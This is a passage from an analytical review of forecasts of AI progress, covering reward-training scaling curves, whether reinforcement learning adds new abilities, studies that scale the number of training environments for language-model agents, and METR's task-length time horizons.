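An invented example shows why a short run may not reveal a recipe's ceiling. Two recipes start from a pass rate of 20%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50%, with B = 1.2 and C<sub>mid</sub> at 5,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 80%, with B = 1 and C<sub>mid</sub> at 14,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
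| 4,000 | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| 8,000 | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| 16,000 | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| 100,000 | 49.2% | 72.6% |

After 4,000 GPU-hours, the recipes' scores differ by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the ordinary variation between runs. Yet recipe X has made about 43% of its possible gain, and recipe Y only about 22%. Any fitting program will return a value for A from the first three rows, but small errors in the scores could make that value almost anything.

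The ScaleRL forecasts avoided this problem because they were made late. The largest run was already at more than four times its C<sub>mid</sub> by the time of the forecast, so the curve had visibly bent. A forecast this late helps a developer decide whether to let a run continue, but it is much less useful to someone with a small proof of concept, whose data normally stop before the bend.

### Forecasts for other tasks

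Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts of performance on benchmarks that differ from the training problems. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear law to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

Within the first 200 steps, the two laws were almost indistinguishable. Both had an average R² (the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. That figure appears to be for the average score over five benchmarks, since fits to single benchmarks ranged from 0.845 to 0.987. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations in each benchmark, which helps in forecasting general progress but not a particular skill.

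The two laws' predictions then diverged. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The copy also trained on coding levelled off on most benchmarks, as the sigmoid had predicted, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. Adding about a tenth more problems was enough to change which law was right, and the quality of the early fits did not indicate this in advance. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average score were highly reliable up to twice the compute, while those for coding and planning varied more.

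The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores for the second copy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and got a ceiling of 48.5% when they counted compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted it in training steps.

They also trained Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family, on the same mathematics problems. Success at mathematics poorly predicted results elsewhere.

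| Benchmark | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

Planning and tool use matter most for agents, and the two models moved in opposite directions on both. One ToolUse task was to get five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made a single correct call to the right tool and stopped. After training, it made the same call, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, and the grader marked the response wrong.

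Cheng and colleagues explain such results with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reward makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this shift spreads to other tasks in proportion to how similar they look to the language model. Performance on another task improves if the favoured strategies also work there, and falls if the task needed a strategy that training made less likely. In this model, the sigmoid and the log-linear law are both approximations over a limited stretch of training, with an error bound that grows roughly with the square of the stretch's length. If that is right, either formula should fit well within the stretch, and a good fit is weak evidence about what happens far outside it.

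### New abilities or better odds?

One possible explanation for the ceiling is that reward training only makes a model's good answers more frequent and can't take it beyond what it could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reward-trained models beat their base models at one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

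For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%, because 256 attempts nearly always include a success on each problem. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 nearly triples to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved in one set. The base model had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two competition problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did widen the range of problems it solved,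 so the limit seemed to come from reward training rather than the size of the network.

Some evidence on the other side comes from longer training. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

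Cheng and colleagues found that training could raise or lower pass@1024. After mathematics training, Qwen's score fell from 90% to 83% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and rose from 77% to 83% on the 2025 edition. These changes are fragile because each edition has only 30 problems, and three of the four problems that switched between solved and unsolved did so because of one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The gains were more robust on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model moves boxes to their targets. Qwen's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% for the copy also trained on coding.

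They also compared solution methods. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained Qwen used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods may not be new to the model, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Over the same questions, the average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly concentrated the model's answers on methods it already used.

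Much of the disagreement is about the word "ability". On one BoxNet problem, the base Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts, while the trained version succeeded 749 times. The base model's true success rate could still have been as high as 0.3%, so training may have only reweighted solutions the base model could already produce. But an agent that gets one attempt would almost always fail at 0.3% and usually succeed at 73%, so for that agent it hardly matters whether the base model already had the skill.

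If reward training mainly makes a pretrained model do more often what it can already do occasionally, its ceiling depends on pretraining, and performance won't keep rising with reward-training compute for long unless the underlying model improves too. Llama 4 Scout's higher ceiling fits this view, though a larger model might also be better at learning from reward. The evidence so far favours this reweighting account for short runs on mathematics, but it doesn't establish a limit for longer or more varied training.

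### The price of each further gain

Even if reward training can keep improving a model, it may become too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, a hundredfold increase in reward-training compute raised the score on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%.

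The training slope was about half the thinking slope, so matching the rise from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the training compute. That figure is rounded up, since a slope of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute implies about 4,300 times. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3, where scores rose from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, implies about 7,400 times.

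Ord attributes the impressive early progress to reward training having started from almost nothing. The table sets pretraining at 1 unit and increases reward training tenfold with each row.

| Reward training, before and after | Total cost, before and after | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |

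The first tenfold increase in reward-training compute adds little to total training compute, but the third multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reward training as for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concluded that if reward-training compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon meet the limit on total training compute and then slow to the general growth rate of about fourfold a year.

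Ord also estimated that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would need a million times more reward training. This is the weakest part of his argument because it assumes that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more thinking, a ratio he takes partly from Jones's work on Hex. Jones's factor of 15 for each tenfold increase in training gives only 225 times more thinking. With that figure, the same reasoning leads to about 50,000 times more reward training, which is still an enormous increase. A ratio measured on a board game also may not hold for language models.

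Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are too sparse for such precise conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original charts, and the slopes were estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In the ScaleRL comparison, the new recipe improved more than twice as fast as the earlier GRPO, though the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also pointed out that reward training has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of extra thinking.

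The reply is right about the uncertainty, but a steeper slope from a better algorithm is no reason to expect more from scaling the old one. The ScaleRL curve is no more encouraging than Ord's argument on this point. Its fitted values imply that any amount of compute beyond the first 100,000 GPU-hours would add at most 1.5 percentage points. However, that applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same 52,000 problems, and new problems or environments might raise the limit.

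Ord was also concerned about the cost of using these models, because much of their improvement comes from longer chains of reasoning, which make every question more expensive to answer. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months. A new capability is still expensive when it first appears, even though its price then falls quickly.

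### Meta's claim of predictable gains

Developers rarely publish the data that would settle these questions. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that reinforcement learning on its new model delivered "smooth, predictable gains". Its charts showed pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising log-linearly with training steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rising smoothly. Meta called the model the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last, according to Fortune (2026).

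The held-out results matter most, since smooth progress on training problems alone could be memorization. Meta also took the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model wasn't gaining reliability by losing diversity. But Yue and colleagues typically saw base models overtake RL-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 is too few to rule out the narrowing they described.

Training steps can also differ in how much compute they use. Cheng and colleagues found that each step took more GPU-hours as answers grew longer. Meta penalized Muse Spark for thinking too long, and on AIME problems the model's reasoning first grew, then shrank sharply, then grew again, a change that Meta called a phase transition. A curve that is smooth when plotted against steps might therefore look different when plotted against compute.

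Most importantly, a curve that looks smooth after a run has finished doesn't show that the final score could have been predicted from the start. Meta's announcement describes fitting a scaling law to small models to compare pretraining recipes, but for reinforcement learning it gives no prediction made partway through a run that could be compared with the final score.

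## Training language-model agents in more environments

Training a model on more varied tasks might raise a ceiling like ScaleRL's. Variety was also one of the three things Kokotajlo expected developers to scale after XLand, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

### The forecast of a "GPT-3 moment"

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that reinforcement learning is where language modelling was before GPT-3. Developers fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and the skills the models learn fail on other tasks. They predict that developers will soon train models on thousands of diverse environments instead, and that these models will adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

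Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the work involved on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person working day and night and spending five minutes on each problem would need about six years to solve them all. The reward training took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A thousand times as much compute would be comparable to the amount used to pretrain a leading model. If a model trained with that much compute practised each task as often as R1 did, it would need a thousand times as many tasks, or about 6,000 years of work. Barnett and colleagues estimate roughly 10,000 years, although they mention tens of thousands at the end.

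They compare these 10,000 years of day-and-night work to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. But if the estimates for those projects count working years of about 2,000 hours, the 10,000 years are more than four times as much work.

Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so the essay proposes replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program provides the right answers, so grading can be automatic. Early tasks might involve replicating small encryption tools, and later ones whole websites or games. Software is abundant online, so it could supply the training tasks, much as existing text supplied the training data for GPT-3.

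The essay appeared in June 2025 on the website of Mechanize, a company that was hiring engineers to work on such environments, so Mechanize had a commercial interest in the prediction. That doesn't make the prediction wrong, but the evidence for its central claim is thin. The figure of 10,000 years estimates how much work would use up a compute budget, not how much practice a model needs before it can handle unfamiliar tasks. Barnett and colleagues rely on the analogy with GPT-3 for the amount of practice, so they assume the transfer to unfamiliar tasks that they most need to establish.

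They acknowledge that good tests are hard to write and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that replication training would make a model competent at management or at planning outside software. But they give no date for the GPT-3 moment and no score that would count as reaching it, so the forecast is hard to check.

### Three meanings of "environment scaling"

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things. The example in the table is a simulated online shop where an agent answers customers.

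| What grows | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | the agent handles the same refund requests many more times | the tasks and the rules |
| Tasks | customers also ask for exchanges and warranty repairs | the rules |
| Environments | the agent also works in a hospital booking system with its own tools | neither has to |

An environment's rules include the actions the agent can take, what it can observe, how the world responds and what feedback it gets. An agent gets better at particular tasks by attempting them more often, and more versatile under one set of rules by training on more tasks. It needs environments with new rules to get practice at working out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

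By these definitions, replication training would mostly add tasks. If the model always writes code in the same kind of workspace, each new program changes the goal but not the rules. Training on a thousand replicated programs might then make the model a much better programmer without giving it the general adaptability that Barnett and colleagues predict.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether two environments differ. A set of test agents would run in both, and the records of what they saw, did and received as feedback would be compared. If no agent's records differ, the environments are the same for practical purposes, however different their code. This test catches differences that exist only in the code, but it doesn't filter out other trivial ones. For example, two mazes with different wall colours would count as different environments because they produce different observations.

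Zhang and colleagues argue for adding environments, but they accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. They also agree that careful human design is often the fastest way to get a good environment.

### A proposed law for generalization

In 2021, Alexander Meulemans, David Lindner and Florian Dorner proposed an experiment that would have given forecasters a better basis for extrapolating from XLand. They would train many agents with the same algorithm while varying the complexity of the problems, the size of the network, the compute and the amount of experience. For each level of complexity, they would record how much compute an agent needed to reach a fixed standard on tasks it hadn't seen. Plotting compute against complexity would then give a curve similar to Jones's for Hex boards of different sizes.

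They suggested measuring complexity by the number of situations an agent can be in, the number of games it may have to play and the number of actions it can take. Other players would add a fourth dimension. If an agent follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each situation in each game, the number of possible rules is

(number of actions)<sup>situations × games</sup>

With 4 actions, 10 situations and 2 games, there are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>12</sup>, possible rules. With 4 games there are 4<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>. If the amount of training needed grew in proportion, adding games would soon become impractical. Meulemans and colleagues expected it to grow far more slowly, because a network can use what it learns in one situation in others like it. The experiment would measure how much training this saves.

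DeepMind hadn't released XLand, and running it many times would have been very expensive, so the proposal also described a cheaper version with simple objects moving on a flat surface. One reply suggested measuring how many more examples of the same problems would make up for having fewer kinds of problem.

Language-model researchers still lack such a law. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists environment scaling laws as future work. The studies below vary the number of environments or tasks but have no common scale of complexity.

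### Agent-World: from 0 to 1,978 environments

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University of China and the technology company ByteDance, is the largest of these experiments by number of separate rule sets. The researchers built 1,978 environments, each with a database and software tools for reading or changing it. They took themes from descriptions of real online services, tool manuals and product plans. One language-model agent searched the web for data on each theme and organized it into a database, and another wrote the tools and tests for them. The researchers kept a tool if it ran and passed more than half of its tests, which left 19,822 tools.

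The researchers generated tasks in two ways. In the first, a program picked a chain of tools, favouring pairs in which one tool needs the other's output, such as creating an order and then looking up its details. A language model then wrote a request that the chain would answer, without naming the tools. In the second, a language model wrote both a request and a program that solved it, which allowed loops and conditions. An agent attempted each task five times, and the researchers discarded tasks it couldn't solve consistently at least twice.

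Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first learned to imitate a ByteDance model from 40,000 recordings of it doing tasks, then trained on 5,000 tasks with reinforcement learning.

To measure the effect of variety, Dong and colleagues trained models with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. They averaged the scores on tests of database work, web search, conversations that need several rounds of tool use, and airline customer service. The average rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. It rose markedly between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly up to 1,978.

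The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the gain in the average. The database score rose from 4.8% to 19.9%, but that test appears to have only 21 tasks, so the model went from solving about one of them to about four.

The trained models also improved on tests less similar to their training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.5% on Claw-Eval, a test of AI assistants, compared with 25.6% for the original Qwen3 model. But the paper's main results don't support the claim in its abstract that its models consistently outperform strong proprietary ones. All four proprietary models in the comparison scored higher overall than the larger Agent-World model on each of the three main test suites.

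### Can a forecaster extend the Agent-World curve?

The score at zero environments matches the average for the original Qwen3-8B, which had no Agent-World training. The first step on the curve therefore combines the benefit of variety with the benefit of being trained at all, including by imitating another model. The step from 10 environments to 100 is better evidence of the benefit of variety, but the scaling analysis has no stated control for the total amount of training. If each environment came with its own tasks, the model trained on 100 environments also had more tasks to practise.

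The smaller gains at the end are also hard to interpret, because both a log-linear law and a sigmoid approaching its ceiling would produce them. The number of environments grew tenfold from 10 to 100, but only fivefold from 100 to 500 and about fourfold from 500 to 1,978. Under a log-linear law, the second and third steps would therefore bring 70% and 60% as much improvement as the first. Going from 2,000 environments to 20,000 would bring another large gain under the log-linear law but almost none under the sigmoid.

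The same process made all the environments, so they probably share features that a forecaster can't detect from the number of environments. The next thousand might resemble the first thousand more closely than the first ten resembled one another. Performance would then level off as environments were added, even if different kinds of environments would still improve it.

Dong and colleagues also had another agent study the trained model's failures and generate new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Two rounds of this process raised the larger model's database score from 29.5% to 38.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. As with XLand's task filter, the benefit of more tasks depended partly on how the researchers selected them.

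Agent-World had about as many environments as in the Mechanize forecast, but far less training experience. If each of its 5,000 reward-training tasks would take a person an hour, all of them would take about seven months of day-and-night work, compared with 10,000 years in the forecast. Agent-World's results therefore can't confirm or refute a prediction about training on that scale.

### WebGym: unseen websites

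*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to use real websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It combined ten existing collections of tasks and split the more complicated tasks into easier versions. For example, a request to find a concert by a prize-winning pianist could yield one task about the pianist and another about the concert. This gave 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. The actions are the same on every site, so by Zhang and colleagues' definitions WebGym mainly adds tasks, although an agent still has to navigate each new site.

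A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters learned only from those of its own attempts that GPT-4o judged successful. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that never appeared in training. GPT-4o scored 27.1% with a similar prompt.

Bai and colleagues also compared several training setups, which helps show how much of this improvement came from variety.

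| Training setup | Best success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed, mostly harder tasks | 31.0% | |
| All subject areas, mostly harder tasks | 34.5% | +3.5 points |
| All subject areas, easy tasks only | 36.9% | +2.4 points |
| All subject areas and difficulties, sampled at random | 38.2% | +1.3 points |
| The same, with fewer steps allowed per attempt | 42.9% | +4.8 points |

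The runs in the first two rows used the same training recipe and come close to isolating the effect of variety. Restoring the missing subject areas added 3.5 points, about a fifth of the total improvement over the untrained model. A shortage of fresh tasks can't explain this gain, because even the smaller set had about 150,000 tasks for only 36,000 attempts. With 1,167 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this is suggestive evidence that variety helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

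The largest gain in the table came from cutting the step limits by a third, not from variety. The shorter limits stopped the agent from learning from long, wandering attempts that happened to succeed. A forecaster who credited the whole improvement to WebGym's size would expect too much from a larger version.

Each agent also made only 36,000 attempts, so it can have tried at most about an eighth of the 292,092 tasks, much as AdA could have seen only a small part of its task pool. The easy tasks seem to have helped because they covered so many websites. When Bai and colleagues favoured harder tasks, the agent kept repeating the same ones, and its test scores eventually began to fall.

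### Corecraft: one detailed environment

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, building a single simulated company that sells computer parts. It has more than 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for working with them. Experts wrote the tasks and the criteria for judging each answer. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on one pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

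The model also improved on tests it hadn't trained for.

| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Calling a single function | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, 108 long tasks in many applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Customer service for another shop is similar to the training tasks, but Toolathlon includes less similar ones, such as marking students' work and managing servers. After training, the model solved 19 of Toolathlon's tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before.

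One failure by GPT-5.2 suggests how such transfer could happen. Corecraft's search tool returns at most ten results per search. When GPT-5.2 was asked for every November order of a product, it received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete. Learning to check for missing results would help an agent in many other applications.

So an agent can gain transferable skills from one environment, and forecasters shouldn't assume that the number of environments determines how widely its abilities will transfer. Mehta and colleagues suggest that realism and expert design caused the transfer, but their results can't show this because they trained only one model and didn't compare Corecraft with simpler versions of itself or with a larger set of cheaper environments. They also work for Surge AI, which makes Corecraft, so they have an interest in detailed environments,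 just as Mechanize has an interest in numerous environments.

### Counting environments

These projects count very different things.

| Project | Published count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft | 1 | a simulated company with 1,000 training tasks |
| Agent-World | 1,978 | databases, each with its own tools |
| WebGym | 127,645 | websites, all used through the same browser actions |

*Weblica*, a paper by Apple researchers (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), gives a less exact figure, describing training on "thousands of diverse environments and tasks". Some are saved copies of real websites, and a language model wrote others. This count doesn't distinguish new rules from new goals. If developers report ten times as many environments next year, forecasters will need to know what counts as an environment before they can tell whether variety has increased.

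### When more variety helps and when it doesn't

To isolate the effect of variety, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) kept the amount of practice fixed at 20,000 coding problems. One model practised on a single type of problem and another on four types. The model trained on four types scored higher on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. The result supports the idea behind the Mechanize forecast, but an increase from one type to four is much smaller than an increase to thousands.

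Results with larger numbers of environments have been less encouraging. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems. Training on 50 environments raised its average score from 49.2 to 50.2, and training on 300 raised it to only 50.4. Combining the environments into multi-part problems worked better, giving 50.8 with 50 environments and 51.9 with 300. Fifty combined environments therefore did slightly better than 300 separate ones, although all these differences are small.

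*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) found that adding training environments eventually made agents worse. The researchers trained agents that work with both images and text, first keeping the total amount of training fixed. Scores fell once there were too many environments, but each environment also got less training as more were added. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 256 training samples per environment, so that total training grew with the number of environments. The success rate in familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160, despite four times as much training. In unfamiliar environments, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160.

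This is hard to reconcile with Agent-World, where scores were still rising at 1,978 environments. The added environments may have been less useful in one study than in the other, or learning some of them may have interfered with learning the rest, as happened with skills in the ray-interference experiments. Agent-World's models were also first trained to imitate another model, which may have made it easier to train them with rewards across varied environments. No experiment has separated these explanations, so a forecaster can't assume that returns will diminish at the same point in one project as in another.

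More training can also reduce transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which language-model agents steadily improved in their training environments while getting worse in environments they hadn't seen. Developers who tracked only the training environments would have missed the decline.

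## Language-model agents from 2019 to 2026: growth in the length of tasks completed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares language-model agents from competing companies by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Its data start with GPT-2 in 2019. Forecasters extrapolate from these data much as Kokotajlo extrapolated from XLand, but they plot task length against release date rather than model size or compute.

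### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The current suite has 228 tasks, all graded by software and mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

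METR first pays professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

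P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 12 hours, and METR's published figures imply a β of about 0.6. The formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The chance falls to 80% at about 70 minutes, the model's 80% time horizon.

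A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of completing a particular 12-hour task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and an experienced employee would often be faster.

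### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
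| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), the January update that introduced the current task suite. METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that the suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

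Between the two updates, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat (METR 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). A strong agent succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only among the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction and the earlier figures don't, so the increase from Opus 4.5 was probably a little larger than the table shows.

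The choice of tasks had a bigger effect. When METR moved to the new suite in January, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

### Testing an extrapolation

The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

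Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes on 24 February 2025 and predicts the horizon 346 days later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A doubling time of 207 days, close to the original seven months, gives

60 minutes × 2<sup>346/207</sup> ≈ 3.2 hours

and a doubling time of 89 days gives 14.8 hours. METR measured 12 hours. The faster rate was therefore much closer, and the slower prediction lies below the whole 95% interval.

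This only partly supports the faster rate, because METR fitted that rate partly to models released during the year it is supposed to predict. The starting value also predates the March correction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The evidence against the slower rate is stronger. METR tried many other analyses of the Opus 4.6 results, and the lowest horizon it reported was 5 hours and 9 minutes, still well above the slower rate's prediction of 3.2 hours. Starting from 60 minutes, that lowest figure implies a doubling time of about 146 days, and the standard estimate implies 97.

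Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 erred in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting on 14 January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case growth had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours three weeks after her prediction, and by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

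Small differences in the growth rate matter more over longer periods. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), stands by the original paper's extrapolation that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. They would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every 207 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. He also describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, in which each doubling can take less time than the last. Changing how quickly the doublings shorten moves the model's forecast for an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

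### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's data alone leave some doubt about how much growth has accelerated. The new tasks account for part of the apparent acceleration, because the doubling time since 2024 was longer on the old suite, at 109 days. METR has also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimates how long the others take. If those estimates are consistently too high, recent models look more capable than they are, and growth in 2025 looks faster than it was.

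Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. He interpreted this as growth perhaps 50% faster than before.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model, provides a partly separate check. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that growth in the best score accelerated in April 2024 to about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. The index rose 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 (125.8, March 2023) to o1 (142.3, December 2024), and about 25 points in the next 21 months, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (167, September 2026).

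Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At about 8 points a year, the implied rate before April 2024, the horizon would double every seven and a half months. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months. These figures are close to METR's original rate and the four-month doubling its more recent results suggest. Because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested, the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between unrelated measurements would be. It still makes random noise in METR's tasks an unlikely explanation for the whole speed-up.

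It is less clear how far the acceleration extends. Epoch AI found it on three measures, but notes that they concentrate on programming and mathematics, the subjects that best suit reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that doesn't let models use external tools, although that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that equal steps on these scales may not be equal improvements in capability, as with points in StarPilot. "Faster" therefore always means faster on a particular scale. This limits claims about intelligence in general, but it doesn't affect forecasts of next year's time horizon. For those forecasts, the change of slope since 2024 appears to be real.

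### A benchmark that rose from 0.5% to 62.7%

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more abruptly than these aggregates. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns to solve unfamiliar, abstract game environments. AdA had a similar skill in 2023, but only within XLand. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

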